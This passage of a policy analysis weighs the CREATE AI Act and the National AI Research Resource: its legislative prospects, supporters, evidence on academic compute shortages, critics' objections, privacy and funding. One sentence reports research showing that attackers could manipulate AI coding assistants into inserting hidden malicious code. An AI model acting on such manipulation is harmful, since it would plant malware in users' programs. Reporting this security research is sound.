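The House committee's vote in June is the last formal step on record for either bill, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. For the bill to become law on its own before then, both chambers would have to pass the same text, and the House substitute and S. 4441 still differ. House leaders could use a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill is a natural candidate for this procedure because nobody voted against it in committee. In the Senate, the quickest route would again be unanimous consent, if no senator objected.

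Congress could also include the CREATE AI Act in a year-end spending or defense bill. The act would then not need a separate floor vote in each chamber, but the larger bill's negotiators would have to agree to include it.

If none of this happens, both bills will lapse. Their sponsors will have to introduce new ones in 2027, collect cosponsors again and win new committee votes, because a committee's approval does not carry over from one Congress to the next.

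## The arguments for and against the bill

Supporters of the CREATE AI Act argue that researchers outside large companies lack the compute and data they need, that a shared National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) would provide both, and that the NAIRR needs legislation. Someone could agree that researchers lack these resources but doubt that the NAIRR would help, or support the NAIRR but see little need for the bill. Critics have mostly objected to the NAIRR itself, and the most detailed critique was published almost two years before the bill was introduced.

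### Who supports it

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) led the call for the NAIRR, according to an opinion article in The Hill, three of whose authors held HAI appointments. Stanford HAI (2022) described a research system short of compute and data and losing talent. It also warned that opening the NAIRR from the start to small businesses with federal grants could delay the launch, but every version of the bill admits them. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025), which argues for federal support of basic AI research, calls the NAIRR and a related Energy Department programme "critical first steps".

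The House Science Committee listed endorsements of the earlier bill, H.R. 5077, from OpenAI, Google, IBM, the Information Technology Industry Council (a trade association) and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) has a shorter list for the current bill: the Council again, IEEE-USA, which represents engineers, and SeedAI, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. The committee gives no reasons for the endorsements, and the shorter list does not show that OpenAI, Google or IBM changed their minds.

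All three companies contribute to the pilot and have commercial reasons to support the idea. Students who learn on a company's tools may later become its customers, and a larger NAIRR could buy cloud time. The Center for AI Policy was presumably interested in safety research, for which the 2023 bill reserved compute.

### Do researchers lack compute and data?

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions around the world. A typical respondent could use four graphics processors (GPUs) for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not spread one job across several machines. A professor at an American liberal arts college reported that the whole institution had four GPUs, all in one desktop computer.

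The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so frustrated people may have been more likely to answer. The 66% counted as dissatisfied also include everyone who gave the middle score of three out of five. But other evidence is consistent with the finding. A participant in an NSF workshop complained that jobs needing several GPUs sit in shared campus queues and never run, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). In a survey of language researchers from universities and companies, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 87.8% of respondents had access to 9.7% of the GPUs, while fifteen people, each with more than 100 GPUs, had access to 85.6%.

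Supporters often cite industry's share of prominent models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models in 2025, or 91.6%, and universities produced one on their own, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation, so the figure covers who builds leading models, a narrower matter than who can do useful research. The same report found that developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. This may matter more to outside researchers, and extra compute would not make that code public.

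Academics have also continued to publish research on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted 4,851 foundation model papers with a senior author in academia and 1,425 with one in industry at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, although papers from institutions with more processing power tended to be cited more.

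Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, found only a weak link between GPU power and citations in language research. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their hardware, the top fifth by GPU power had 84% to 90% of the total power each year but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Papers with ten times as much GPU power ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations, after adjusting for topic and other factors.

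These results are good evidence that a lot of valuable work needs little compute. They are weaker evidence against a shortage, because published papers leave out the experiments that groups abandoned for lack of compute. Papers also understate the compute their authors used. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's account, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated.

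Demand for the pilot also suggests a shortage, though less clearly than NSF implies. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, reported "high demand", with more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. Her slides do not show how many of the remaining requests NSF had rejected and how many were still waiting. She also reported that 80% of partners' resources were in use, so some went unused even while applicants went without. This may be partly because what partners offered did not match what researchers wanted. The resources were also free, which tends to inflate requests.

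The pilot has grown since then. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. It had also reached 6,000 students by its second anniversary, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Even if each team had ten people, the total would be about 15,000, compared with the 50,000 in the Task Force's plan.

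The evidence of problems with data consists mostly of researchers' complaints. Researchers who answered an early NSF request for information said that they lacked large datasets in their fields, spent a lot of effort cleaning data, and struggled to use sensitive records lawfully. At the NSF workshop, Zhenhong Hu of the University of Florida said that many fields, health care in particular, do not share or standardise their data. These problems are probably real, but nobody has measured them as carefully as the GPU shortage, and more computers would not solve them.

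### Would a shared public resource fix it?

No plausible NAIRR budget would let universities match the leading companies. The only version of the bill that specified an amount, Lofgren's 2024 substitute, authorized $430 million a year. That is about 0.2% of the roughly $220 billion that Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026, as Fortune reported in October 2026. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since Amazon also builds warehouses and rents much of its computing to customers. But even a tenth of Amazon's total would be about fifty times the amount in Lofgren's substitute.

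The pilot is much smaller than that. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimated in *The NAIRR Pilot* (2024) that the initial machines had the combined capacity of about 5,000 H100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chip at the time. Meta alone intended to buy 350,000 that year. Most of the pilot's machines also had other users. The computing time set aside for AI projects would have been enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4, and NSF had to divide it among many teams. One ageing supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of the capacity, and the Energy Department planned to retire it in October 2024. New donors have since joined, including the cloud company Voltage Park, which gave one million H100 hours, according to NSF. That is enough to run about 114 of the chips for a year.

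However, $430 million a year would buy a lot of computing for ordinary research groups. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with four H100s at about $130,000 in 2024. NSF could buy roughly 1,300 of these a year if it split the money as the Task Force proposed, with most going to providers and a little under half of the providers' share going to equipment. This estimate is generous because it leaves nothing for storage or networks. A group could use one machine to train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in eight days. Few academics could do that in 2024, when only 17% of the survey's respondents were training even small models from scratch.

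Supporters can also reply that much valuable research does not involve training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an influential model that links images and text. Researchers first credited its success to its training objective, but controlled experiments showed three years later that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Experiments like these need enough compute to train several comparable models, but the models can be fairly small.

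Several pilot projects study existing models. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University is a service for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Antypas said its purpose is to let scientists "probe and alter internals of trillion-parameter AI models". According to NSF, University of Utah students are testing whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy.

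Two other teams have already produced results without needing a computer on the scale of Meta's. A Cornell team built KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI systems tie and untie knots, and found that the systems untied simple knots well but did worse as the knots became more complex. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code to programs that looked normal.

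NSF chose these examples, so they show what the pilot can support but not how well a typical project does. Nobody has compared the teams that received compute with similar teams that did not. Interpretability research also requires access to a model's parameters, which companies often withhold. A researcher with plenty of NAIRR compute could study open models in detail but might only be able to send queries to a closed one.

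Better software settings can also reduce the need for more computers. Khandelwal and colleagues used them to train Pythia-1B in 72 GPU-days, down from the original 192. Many groups could presumably get more out of the hardware they have. This is partly an argument for the NAIRR, whose staff would train users, but better settings are also a cheaper alternative to some of its hardware.

A shared resource could still serve the universities that need it least. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive class, made up about 71% of users of NSF's shared computing from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate the pilot, but the causes probably remain, because writing a good application takes time and technical help, and teachers at smaller colleges have less of both. The bill addresses this mainly through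 training and user support, which would help people who have already heard of the NAIRR and have time to apply.

### Would it strengthen the companies that supply it?

The most detailed critique is *Democratize AI?* (2021), a submission to the Task Force from the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, which study technology's effects on society. The two groups argued that the government would have to license compute from the large technology companies, because only they could supply enough in the short or medium term. In their view, public money would then go to the companies whose dominance made the NAIRR seem necessary, researchers would come to depend on those companies' software, and the companies would become harder to regulate. They wanted the government to drop the shared infrastructure and spend the money on scholarships, research into AI's harms and ways to give the public control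 over the technology.

The critics' prediction was partly wrong. The pilot's initial compute came from federal laboratories and university centres. By the end of March 2025, agencies were supporting 266 projects and companies were supporting 172, with some projects supported by both. But Antypas's slides also show that the largest awards relied on industry and the Energy Department, so the prediction was more accurate for large-scale work.

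AI Now has remained sceptical. Its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, questioned the pilot's aims in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). The Open Markets Institute's *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short* similarly criticises a broader plan for $32 billion in public AI spending for lacking any guarantee that the money would not go to dominant companies. Neither criticised the CREATE AI Act specifically.

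The article in The Hill answers critics from both directions. Some free-market critics thought the government should leave the job to private companies, which could give researchers cloud credits. The Stanford affiliates proposed that the government pay for commercial credits at first and build a public cloud for the long term. This proposal is a good answer to AI Now only if the government builds the public cloud. Both 2026 texts rely mainly on resources that others provide, so AI Now's objection applies more strongly to them than to the 2023 bill. Foushee's amendment on interoperability would make it somewhat easier for researchers to switch suppliers, if NSF's guidelines had any effect.

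Donations raise a related problem, because a researcher who uses a company's free credits to test that company's model has a reason to avoid annoying it, even if the company never asks for anything. The 2025 bill's donation clause has no safeguard against this. The simplest protection would be a budget large enough for NSF to replace any donor that left.

### Privacy, misuse and overlap

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society also wanted the Task Force to recommend a pause until the government had solved the privacy problems of sharing its data. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, recommends one technical safeguard, federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends out only the resulting updates. He notes that an attacker can sometimes recover details of the records from the updates or the finished model.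 Klosowski, who founded a company in this field, wants NSF to try the method on a small scale and publish the costs and results before expanding it.

The bill now does less to address these concerns, because the 2026 texts drop the earlier cybersecurity requirements and research audits. Other laws on privacy and research security would still apply.

AI Now and Data & Society worried more about discrimination, surveillance and carbon emissions than about deliberate misuse. Misuse is also possible, since the Louisiana team's work on coding assistants could help attackers as well as defenders. But the pilot would be a poor place to build a dangerous model, because NSF reviews projects and no single team gets much of the compute.

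The NAIRR could also overlap with Energy Department programmes. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* distinguishes it from FASST, a proposed Energy Department programme for AI in science and national security. FASST would work on the department's own problems, whereas the NAIRR would serve researchers in any field. The distinction is reasonable, but a chemist using AI to design battery materials could fit either programme, and both would need money from Congress. The Energy Department has since offered $293 million for AI research under the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative on AI in science. Applicants for the first phase had about six weeks to apply, and Allen and Taufer think this short deadline may favour institutions with established teams. A smaller university might therefore still need the NAIRR.

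### Does the NAIRR need a law?

Obernolte and Beyer wanted a law to make the NAIRR permanent after President Trump repealed the order behind the pilot, according to Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025). The NAIRR has so far continued without one. NSF has since funded the operations center, which it says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended.

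Two administrations have supported the programme, but a third might not. NSF could then let it end without a vote in Congress. Its awards also expire. The operations center's award runs for five years, and the award behind ACCESS, NSF's general system for sharing research computers, ends in 2027. A law normally stays in force until Congress changes it, so having one would let universities plan around the NAIRR with more confidence. S. 4441 would give them more security than the House substitute, which makes the NAIRR conditional on the pilot's success.

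The bill would not provide any money. The Computing Research Association (CRA), whose members include university computing departments and which would likely benefit from the bill, analysed the 2025 version in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). CRA warned that if Congress created the NAIRR but did not fund it, NSF would have to take the money from its other work, which could leave researchers with less funding. CRA doubted that private donations could make up the difference, and asked whether it would be prudent to maintain the programme without federal support.

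CRA was right about the risk but may have overstated what the bill requires of NSF. NSF could comply by running a small NAIRR, which would give researchers a permanent programme with little compute.

NSF's finances make CRA's warning more serious now. In fiscal 2025 its total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%, according to Allen and Taufer. In July 2026 the OSTP director, Michael Kratsios, told the House Science Committee that federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The $5 billion pledged for AI in research will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and the NAIRR could receive some of it with or without the bill. But scientists may be worse off if they get free computing and lose the grants that pay their students.

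Committee members also asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up. He said he was not aware of the details. So even an appropriation does not guarantee that researchers will get the money on time. A statutory duty to run the NAIRR would give Congress stronger grounds to object if NSF neglected it.

A law could also secure the help that other agencies now give voluntarily. This might matter because the pilot at first relied on Summit for most of its computing capacity, which the Energy Department could withdraw by retiring that one machine. But the House substitute leaves the department so much discretion that it could probably still do this.

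The bill's clearest practical addition would be to let NSF keep any user fees. NSF can already accept donated computing, run a portal and pay an operator without the bill.
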